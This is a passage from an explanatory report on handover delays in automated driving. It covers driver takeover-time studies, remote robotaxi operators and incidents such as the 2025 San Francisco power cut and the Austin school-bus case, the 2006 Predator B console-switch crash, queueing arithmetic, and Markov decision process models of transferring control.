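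If it is one, a driver with a seven-second budget must act within three seconds. Under the model of Zhang and colleagues and the lognormal spread estimated above, about 18% of drivers would miss that limit with free hands and no other traffic to consider. With a device in hand and traffic around, about 47% would miss it, even though only about 3% would fail to make any input within the seven seconds. In the earlier deadline example, the break-even point was about one late driver in ten. Whether a handover stays within that limit therefore depends heavily on whether "in time" means touching the controls or having enough time left to use them.

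### Do longer time budgets always help?

More warning helps at first, because drivers use only part of the extra time before acting. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, leaving most of that second for the manoeuvre. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, increasing the warning time from five seconds to seven raised the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so the average time left after takeover grew from 2.9 to 4.1 seconds.

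Experiments customarily give drivers seven seconds to take over, but there is little evidence that this is enough. Gold and colleagues noticed that drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommend between five and fifteen seconds. Eight of those studies recommended a time at least as long as the longest they had tested. The recommendations therefore mostly show that more time was better within the range tested, and don't establish when extra time stops helping.

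Giving drivers more time probably stops helping at some point. Wan and Wu tested time budgets from three seconds to one minute and considered ten seconds acceptable. From results like these, Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U, improving as the budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly getting worse. They drew this curve to summarise the literature and did not fit it to data. Its outcome scale also combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high past the peak. The curve is therefore not evidence that a long budget causes crashes.

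Early warnings may still do some harm, because a driver who sees an empty road ahead can take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In a study of two-stage warnings that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the two signals, while a nine-second gap led them to pay more attention to their other task. Elderly participants in Yin and Pan's study wanted far more time, preferring 45 seconds to 15.

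Speed also complicates any fixed rule. Tanshi and Söffker judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

An adaptive time budget would vary with the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the Delft study, Liang and colleagues asked drivers after each event how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. Those who had taken over within three seconds wanted a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted about 5.30 seconds. The researchers turned these two preferences into a rule for setting the budget.

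The rule can give a slower driver less warning. A driver expected to take 3.0 seconds to resume control gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, while one expected to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. In the researchers' own data, the preferred budget rose steadily with takeover time, at about 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the median takeover time. A smooth formula like this would avoid the sudden drop.

The study also can't show what a longer budget would do, because every driver had the same seven seconds. Liang and colleagues report that buffers of five to six seconds gave the best results, but drivers had that much time left only if they took over within one to two seconds. The result could mean that extra time helps, that drivers who respond quickly also drive better, or that these drivers were in easier traffic. The researchers suspect that the fastest drivers acted hastily, but this doesn't fit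 well with how relatively gently those drivers braked and steered.

The adaptive rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven-second budget did, with a 13% smaller average error. But seven seconds was easy to improve on because most drivers had said it was too short. A fixed budget of eight or nine seconds would probably also have done better. No participant drove with an adaptive budget.

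Such a system would also have to predict individual takeover times before sending the request. Ayoub and colleagues' model was off by about half a second on average, but it predicted group means, and individual drivers vary much more. A car could use cameras and steering sensors to detect whether the driver is holding a phone or looking away, and it could allow extra time when the prediction is uncertain. But it can allow more time only if it detects the problem that requires a takeover sooner. Liang and colleagues accept that a sudden cut-in by another car leaves nothing to adapt and that the automation must warn or act at once.

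### Takeovers on real roads

Few of these numbers were measured in traffic. According to Martens and Zhang, three of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis took place on roads and two on test tracks. Larger collections of road data exist, but they record a different kind of takeover.

Liang and colleagues review 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. The mean can be that low only if the manufacturers with fast drivers supplied most of the cases, so it is a poor guide to how long drivers in general need.

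Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from cars running openpilot, a driver-assistance program that can either drive the car or only log data while the manufacturer's own system drives. All the cars had Level 2 automation, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road already. For their main analysis, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. They removed those in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

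Many of these drivers took over without a request because they disliked what the car was doing, so there was no request to measure their takeover time from. Wang and Zhou instead measured from the moment the automation switched off. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before that moment, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is partly because pressing the brake often switches the automation off, so the figure does not mean that these drivers needed no time to take over.

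The recordings are more useful for studying what happens after the automation switches off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when this happened. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Averaged over events with braking, time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

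This doesn't mean that the takeovers made matters worse, because time to collision can keep falling for a while even when the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a crash. At a constant closing speed, it falls by one second every second, whoever is driving. Wang and Zhou show that it starts to rise only when the car's braking, relative to the vehicle ahead, exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* the gap. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, that threshold is 0.83 m/s², but steady braking at half that rate would be just enough to avoid a collision.

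Wang and Zhou considered a conflict resolved once, for at least a second, the car had stopped closing in on the vehicle ahead or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level. Conflicts were resolved a median of 2.1 seconds after the automation switched off, but about a quarter remained unresolved after five seconds. These estimates assume that cases in which the sensors lost track of the vehicle ahead were otherwise like the rest. Drivers tended to brake in a short pulse but kept correcting their steering for several seconds.

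Some takeovers had much smaller safety margins. The researchers reviewed 749 takeovers selected for small margins, violent movements or strong reactions, and 323 of them involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In those 323, the median lowest time to collision was 2.5 seconds, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s². Because of this selection, the figures don't show how common such events are.

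The supervising drivers in these recordings should have had an advantage over someone looking up from a game, but many still needed two seconds or more to stop a gap from closing. A Level 3 driver would presumably need at least as long after the first input. The data don't show whether handing over was the right choice, because nobody knows what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

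### What experiments leave out

Takeover times averaged over repeated trials will be too short for most purposes. An ordinary driver might go months between requests, so the first takeover is usually the relevant one. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people went through several conditions, and a second takeover was on average one second faster than the first. Participants in an experiment also know that something is about to happen, and being able to anticipate the request saved another half-second in the few studies that tested it.

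Drivers may respond more slowly in a simulator than on the road because a simulated crash can't hurt them, so they may feel less need to hurry. The effect of a simulator's realism is unclear. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between basic and realistic simulators, but Ayoub and colleagues' model predicted somewhat shorter times in realistic ones, a category that included the few real cars. Simulators are probably better for learning what speeds drivers up or slows them down than for measuring exactly how many seconds they need.

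The most serious gap in the evidence is how a long automated drive affects people's awareness. The Delft participants practised for ten minutes, then got each request after only 30 to 60 seconds of automation. They had little time to get bored, and most of them probably remembered roughly what the traffic had looked like. Zhang and colleagues wanted to examine the duration of automated driving, but many studies hadn't recorded it.

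There are good reasons to expect takeovers to be worse after longer drives. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance applies to people who are trying to pay attention, which a Level 3 driver doesn't have to do. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe how prolonged passive monitoring lowers alertness and can eventually cause drowsiness. The results for tired drivers and for people with closed eyes also suggest that longer drives are worse. Zhang and colleagues treat drivers who have actually fallen asleep as extreme cases that their averages don't cover.

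The takeover times in the meta-analysis can't show how much time an hour of automation adds. They may also hide part of the problem, because a driver who has lost track of the traffic can still put both hands on the wheel and brake within three seconds, which would be recorded as a normal takeover. To detect the loss, researchers have to test what the driver knows about the surrounding cars or observe whether the manoeuvre suits the traffic.

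## What does a remote operator add to the delay and the risk?

A driver who looks up from a game is already in the car, can feel it moving and probably remembers something of the road. A remote operator has none of these advantages and may have been helping a different vehicle in another city ten seconds earlier. Remote help also adds delay, because the images have to arrive, an operator has to be free to look at them, and the response has to travel back to the vehicle.

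Most of the public figures on these delays come from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent questions about remote operators to seven developers of driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied in writing, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, compares their answers, including some they sent later.

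### Where the time goes

Markey asked how long it takes, on average and at worst, for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request. The companies that gave numbers mostly reported only link latency, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, said its latency figure excludes the time needed to assign, review and answer a request.

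| Part of the delay | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| Pictures travel from vehicle to operator | Usually 0.1 to 0.3 s; at worst 0.33 s (Zoox) and 0.5 s (May Mobility) |
| The request waits for a free operator | No figures |
| The operator builds a picture of the scene and chooses an answer | No separate figures |
| The answer travels back | 0.08 s (Motional); others gave one figure for both directions |
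| All of the above together | "A matter of seconds" on average (Waymo) |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures at all.

The link seems to be the smallest part of the delay. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, so a question and its answer spend roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. If "a matter of seconds" means five, that is 6% to 10% of the total. Moving every agent to Arizona would save about a tenth of a second in each direction, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the longer overseas latency as a serious risk. A faster link wouldn't address the office's other objection, that half of Waymo's agents don't need a US driving licence, because that concerns whether agents give the right answer.

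Nobody has published how long operators take to understand a scene on a screen, separately from the rest of the delay. Bainbridge's plant operators had many minutes for this, but a robotaxi agent has seconds and starts again with each vehicle, because Waymo returns agents to a shared pool after every request. This can work only because the companies make the task very small. At Motional, for example, the car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Zoox shows its operators what the vehicle's sensors detect and the software's planned next action. An agent who only has to approve a plan or answer yes or no doesn't need a full picture of the street, but a narrow question makes it easier to miss something it doesn't cover.

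### Steering a vehicle and answering its questions

Latency matters far more to an operator who steers. A remote driver reacts to delayed video, and each steering correction then takes more time to reach the vehicle. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the estimate that 300 milliseconds of latency can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

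Motional's link takes 0.3 seconds one way and 0.08 seconds the other. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but its link gives a realistic example of the delay. In those 0.38 seconds, a car would travel 5.3 metres at 50 km/h or 1.7 metres at 16 km/h, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

That second speed is Tesla's limit. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control of a vehicle, and only as a last resort. The car must be stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) when the operator takes over, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. Before accepting any commands, the software also checks the connection quality and the health of the vehicle's systems. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stuck beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. It lets an agent prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering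 at a fixed angle. When Waymo replied to Markey, agents had used this tool only in training.

In remote assistance, where the automation keeps driving, the delay occurs only once per question, and the vehicle can still brake for a pedestrian in the meantime. Waymo gives the example of an agent who suggested a route around an obstacle just as a cyclist was about to cross that route. The car's software waited for the cyclist to pass before following the suggestion. Zoox also says that its vehicles won't act on advice that conflicts with what their sensors currently detect.

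Strictly speaking, this kind of help involves no transfer of control, but the vehicle's next move may still depend on a person, so the delay matters in much the same way. How much it matters depends on where the vehicle waits. A car that stops in a junction causes problems within a minute, while a truck parked well clear of traffic can wait for an hour. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no specialist answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

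### When many vehicles ask at once

An operator can help only one vehicle at a time, and companies have far fewer operators than vehicles. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one agent for about 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That may be enough, because most cars need no help most of the time, and Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of its own requests for help before an agent answers.

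Suppose ten operators each take an average of 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. Some vehicles will wait even when fewer than 20 requests arrive per minute, because requests bunch together by chance. The table gives the average wait according to Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around the average.

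| Requests per minute | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.2 s |
| 16 | 80% | 6 s |
| 18 | 90% | 20 s |
| 19 | 95% | 50 s |

The wait is negligible when operators are busy half the time, but it grows steeply as they near full capacity. A company that measured response times on an ordinary day, at 16 requests a minute, would find them acceptable and might not realise that vehicles would wait eight times as long at 19 requests a minute.

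Now suppose a power cut raises demand to 40 requests a minute for ten minutes. In that time, 400 requests arrive and the operators clear 200, leaving 200 waiting. The last vehicle to send a request waits ten minutes, and the average wait across all 400 is five minutes.

Recovery can take much longer than the surge did. If demand then drops back to 16 requests a minute, the operators can clear only four backlogged requests a minute, so they need 50 minutes to work through the backlog. A routine request sent half an hour after the surge ends still waits four minutes, and so does an urgent one unless the company can move it to the front of the queue.

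Another reason Erlang's formula breaks down in a power cut is that the requests are no longer independent. Waymo plans its staffing from mileage forecasts and records of demand by city and time of day. This works well for chance variation, because a car needing help with roadworks in Phoenix doesn't make it more likely that a car in Atlanta will need help with a double-parked van. When a power failure darkens hundreds of traffic lights, however, every car in the area faces the same problem at once. Zoox tells Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are in real time, and that it can call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Of these measures, only the last reduces the number of requests.

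### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and stayed there with their hazard lights flashing.

At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., and the chief executive later told Lurie that its teams had cleared the blocked locations before 7 p.m. Officials at a City Hall hearing on the outage had 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs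 testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

Three days after the power cut, Waymo published an explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage caused a spike in these requests and created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

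That explanation broadly fits the queue arithmetic, but Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the waits, and a rough calculation suggests that the explanation is incomplete. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation within the same two hours, there would have been about 58 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could have cleared 140 a minute. For a backlog to form, the requests must have come in much sharper bursts, taken far longer to answer, or reached only a fraction of the agents (Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request). Stopped cars may also have sent repeated requests.

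The link may also have failed. Several experts told Axios at the time that they suspected a loss of mobile coverage, and CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo's centres when the 5G network went down. Waymo's representatives said at the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. Both could have happened in different parts of the city.

A lost connection and a slow response need different remedies. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A connected car in a long queue for an operator may have no such trigger and just keep waiting. It would then have the same fault that the scheduling program Friday had before its researchers added a time limit. If that happened in San Francisco, losing the connection would have been safer than waiting for a response.

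In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who specialises in automated driving, argues that a car deserves the label Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a stable stop while it waits for help. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only Level 3. He also suspects that companies generally manage their queues badly, and that poor sorting of requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. When robotaxis block one another, as some did in San Francisco, answering requests in the order they arrive may achieve little, because the car whose request is first can't move until an agent has freed a car further back in the queue.

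Other critics thought the failure was predictable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, pointed out that California often loses power. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same article that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, however, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and that regulators had created the problem by requiring a connection. Riggs and the critics agree that the cars depended too heavily on getting an answer.

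Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for fire and police crews. Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these changes, because an unneeded confirmation request is like a small unneeded takeover request, and thousands of them delayed the cars that did need help. Waymo did not promise in the post to add more agents or to limit how long a car may stand in a junction waiting for one.

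The following summer, after Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, Lurie complained again and asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The gridlock doesn't show that the changes made after the outage failed, because holiday crowds are a different problem from dark traffic lights.

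### A quick answer that was wrong

Three weeks after the power cut, a remote operator answered a question from a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, in time, but the answer was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the event in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

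At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the far side. The Waymo's software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

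The Waymo was in no danger while it waited, and the law required it to stay there while the bus was loading. A late answer, or none, would have delayed the car by a few seconds. The automation's initial decision was correct, and the request for remote help led to a worse outcome.

Markey's office asks whether the agent saw an outdated picture because of a slow link, and whether the agent held a US driving licence. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's typical latency from its American centres is 0.15 seconds, while this bus stood with its lights flashing long enough for four cars to pass it before the agent replied. The agent worked in Michigan, whereas the licensing complaint concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A misread image, a hasty click or a confusing screen would all fit the published facts. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report doesn't include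 how long the agent looked at the pictures.

The case casts doubt on all seven companies' claim that the vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. That may be true of advice about where to drive. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But the Austin car had requested factual information, presumably because its software could not reliably tell whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. In that situation, the software still operates the wheel and pedals, but it relies on the agent's judgement to decide how to use them.

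The investigation is likely to run into 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated on 20 April 2026, lists the case as ongoing. The NTSB has also added an incident from 25 March since the first report, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

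Waymo had updated its cars' software by 17 November 2025 to stop them passing school buses, and it filed a formal recall that December. On 6 November 2026 the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. These incidents are only partly relevant to remote operators, because a car can also pass a bus without requesting help from one.

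### A hurried switch between consoles

A transfer between two remote control stations can also go wrong, as it did in an aircraft accident in Arizona on the night of 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, along the Mexican border. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the events began when a screen froze.

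The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console controlled the aircraft or the camera. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and stopped the engine. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

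The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers on the second console to those on the first before switching. When his console locked up, he switched without consulting the checklist or moving the lever. He later told investigators that he had been in a "hurry", according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. Control passed to the second console, where the lever was in the middle, and the fuel valve closed.

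The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but couldn't tell why. The second console's main screen showed no engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need any. An alarm sounded, but the system used one tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought they had lost a satellite connection. The pilot then deliberately cut the data link, which should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and circle until he could restore contact. But without an engine it could only glide. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

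The transfer was quick, but by the definition of handover delay it never finished, because the pilot never took a competent action from the new console. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The crew of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had done so in July 2004, after the same kind of switch cut off the fuel.

The NTSB named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, together with the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the room. This is fair but incomplete, because a design in which the normal position of a camera control stops an engine was likely to make someone shut one down by accident eventually, and it already had. Bainbridge's point that operators face the hardest work at the worst moment also applies to this pilot, who had a frozen display, an aircraft he couldn't see and a procedure he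 would rarely have needed.

It isn't clear that he had any reason to hurry. The aircraft was flying normally when the console froze, and he could fall back on its programmed response to a lost link as long as the engine kept running. Matching a few levers would have taken perhaps ten seconds.

### Speed against checking

An extra check takes time and may prevent a mistake. Let *p* be the amount by which a check lowers the chance of a harmful error, *H* the harm such an error would do, *w* the harm that each second of waiting does, and *k* the length of the check in seconds. For a single vehicle, the check is worthwhile if

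*pH* > *wk*.

An agent shouldn't work at the same pace on every request. At the Austin bus stop, *w* was about zero and *H* could have been a child's life, so almost any check that might have caught the error would have been worth making. At a dark junction in San Francisco with a fire engine behind the car, *w* was high, and the confirmation did little to reduce the risk if Waymo is right that its cars already handle dark signals correctly.

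Checking also delays vehicles that don't need it, because all the vehicles share the same operators. In the earlier example, ten operators handle 16 requests a minute, and the average wait is six seconds. If checking adds six seconds to every request, the average wait rises to about 77 seconds, because the operators are then busy 96% of the time. If it adds 15 seconds, they can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as demand stays at that level. But if they make the six-second check on only one request in ten, the average wait rises by about a second.

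A company could choose that tenth by considering the consequences of each possible answer. A wrong "Yes" to the school-bus question leaves the car stopped, while a wrong "No" starts it moving past children, so it would make sense to act on a "Yes" at once and send a "No" to a second agent. If each agent wrongly answers "No" once in a thousand times and their errors are independent, both would do so once in a million. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because glare or a blurred image that misleads the first agent will often mislead the second.

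How companies judge their staff also affects the balance. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. After a mistake, it immediately suspends the agent's certification until the agent has retrained. Motional measures whether an agent completed the request and how long it took to connect and resolve it. Neither company discloses how much weight it gives to speed. An agent with a growing queue and a timer on the screen has an obvious reason to answer quickly, but nothing published shows that this affected the agent in Novi.

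Software can make some checks with almost no delay. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking transfers between consoles while their levers were in different positions. A computer can compare the positions in a fraction of a second, so a pilot who had set the levers correctly would not notice the check. However, a faulty sensor or a jammed lever could then trap control at a console that had stopped working, so such a design needs an override. Techniques for smoothing the transfer itself can also help.

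### How common are these failures?

Three incidents can show how remote help goes wrong, but not how often. People notice a robotaxi stuck in a junction or a crashed drone, but not the thousands of times an agent answered correctly and the car drove on, or the times an agent prevented an accident.

A reliable error rate for school buses can't be calculated, because the count of errors is incomplete and there is no matching count of opportunities to make them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations recorded by Austin's schools and nine by Atlanta's. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week, but that figure covers the whole country, so dividing the violations by it would mean little.

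Waymo also believes that it does better than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer pointed out that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. But people drive nearly all the cars in Austin, so we can't tell from these totals which group was more likely to pass a stopped school bus unless we know how many each encountered.

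NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the software update has the same weakness. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, and more than four million by February 2026. Weekly incidents would therefore have doubled even if the rate per mile hadn't changed. Bus drivers and schools were also watching for Waymos by then, so they probably reported a larger share of incidents. The finding does show that the update didn't solve the problem, which is serious because these cars drive near children.

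Overall safety figures don't isolate the effect of remote operators either. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If that is accurate, the whole system, including its remote agents, performs well on average. But the figure doesn't show whether the agents improved that result or slightly worsened it. It also covers very few citywide power cuts, so it is weak evidence of how the system performs during one.

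All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help or how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That share could have fallen because the cars got better at getting around obstacles, because other kinds of request became more common, or both. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle and audits them regularly, so it could presumably calculate how often its agents are wrong and how long the slowest 1% of answers take, but its reply to Markey includes neither figure.

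## How do planners represent a transfer that takes time?

Software that plans handovers can also use records of how long people take to respond. Some planners instead treat a change of controller as immediate, so they can recommend a handover that makes the machine less safe, even when the rest of the model is right.

This kind of planning usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A standard algorithm then produces a policy, which gives the best action for every state. The policy can only account for what the designer included in the state.

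### What goes wrong when switching is instant

Suppose an automated car is *n* steps away from a hazard, where a step might be one second. The car fails to avoid the hazard 10% of the time if the automation is in control when it gets there, 2% if the person is in control, and 50% if control is still being transferred and neither is properly driving. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

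A planner that assumes control switches instantly predicts a 2% failure rate after a handover at any distance, even with one step left, so requesting the handover early doesn't improve the predicted outcome. Designers often also set the planner to limit the person's effort. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to let the automation drive until the last step and hand over there.

If the person gains control with probability 0.5 in each step after a request, the last-step handover fails 26% of the time, and never asking would have been much safer. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* notes that "things continue to happen in the environment while a decision is pending", and the planner's model leaves this out.

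### Adding the transfer to the state

The solution is a state with three parts: the machine's situation, who is in control, and how far a transfer has progressed. In the example, the situation is the number of steps left. The other two parts together give three possibilities: the automation is in control and has not sent a request, a request is waiting for a response, or the person is in control. Without a record of the transfer's progress, the planner could not distinguish a car that sent a request one step ago from one that had never sent a request.

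The planner works backwards from the hazard. Let *R*(*n*) be the chance of failure when a request is out and *n* steps remain. At the hazard itself, *R*(0) = 0.50. Before that, each step gives the person an even chance of gaining control, so

*R*(*n*) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × *R*(*n* − 1).

This gives *R*(1) = 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, then *R*(2) = 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.14, and in general *R*(*n*) = 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.5ⁿ.

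| Steps left when the request goes out | Chance that the person isn't in control in time | Chance of failure after asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% | Automation keeps control |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | Automation keeps control |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8% | Ask |
| 4 | 6.3% | 5% | Ask |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.8% | Ask |

Asking is worthwhile only when at least three steps remain. This is the earlier deadline calculation, except that 0.5ⁿ replaces the share of people who are late, and being late has a lower failure rate. Writing it as an MDP lets the designer add more actions and still find the best policy with the same method. Engineers can also repeat the calculation for every position of an aircraft to map how long it can wait for its pilot.

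It also helps to let the automation withdraw a request. Suppose it regains full control one step after withdrawing. If the driver hasn't responded with one step left, the automation should withdraw, because that lowers the chance of failure from 26% to 10%. A request sent two steps before the hazard then leads to failure only 6% of the time (half of 2% plus half of 10%), so it becomes worth making. This assumes the automation still performs as well as before, which is doubtful if the driver has just grabbed the wheel.

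The designer can also divide the transfer into stages. A model with a single "request out" stage does not distinguish a driver who has looked up from one who is still reading. It also makes one step the most likely delay, while real takeover times usually peak somewhat later. If everyone instead needs exactly one step to look up and one to take control, the average delay is still two steps, but asking the driver to take over with two steps left fails 2% of the time instead of 14%, and asking with one step left fails 50% of the time instead of 26%.

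Some models instead place the delay after the person has begun to respond. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulated driver's actions join a queue and reach the car a set number of steps later, which represents the lag between a decision and its effect. A planner using such a driver would need to include the queued actions in its state. *Flip-Team* (2026) is closer to the example above. It models takeover as a game between a person and a machine, in which a human attempt has some probability of succeeding at each step.

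### Asking, waiting and taking control back

Scerri and colleagues learned from their scheduling program, Friday, that a request followed by a fixed time limit was too rigid. They replaced it with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of actions planned in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the automation decide. Another action, D, gains time but has a drawback, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. A strategy can include asking the human, gaining time and asking again before the automation decides.

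To compare strategies, the researchers extend the integral given earlier to include the penalty and benefit of gaining more time. Delaying a meeting by 15 minutes returns the penalty for waiting to what it was 15 minutes before.

The automation should take a decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected benefit of the person's better judgement. If the loss grows at a constant rate and the chance of a response each minute stays the same, this comparison never changes, so if asking was right at first, the automation should keep waiting indefinitely. A time limit makes sense when the loss grows faster over time, as it does for a car approaching a wreck, or when the chance of a response falls.

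Extra time helps most when the chance of a prompt response is neither very high nor very low, because a person who nearly always responds quickly doesn't need it and one who hardly ever responds won't use it. A car usually gains time by slowing down. In the earlier example, if braking turned two remaining steps into four, the failure rate after asking would fall from 14% to 5%. The failure rate for never asking is 10%, so braking and asking would be safer if the braking itself added less than five percentage points of risk.

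Scerri and colleagues turned these ideas into an MDP. Each state records who has the decision, whether they have responded, the time, the user's location and the meeting's status. At each step, Friday can ask, wait, delay the meeting or announce whether its user will attend. The MDP for one meeting has 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely.

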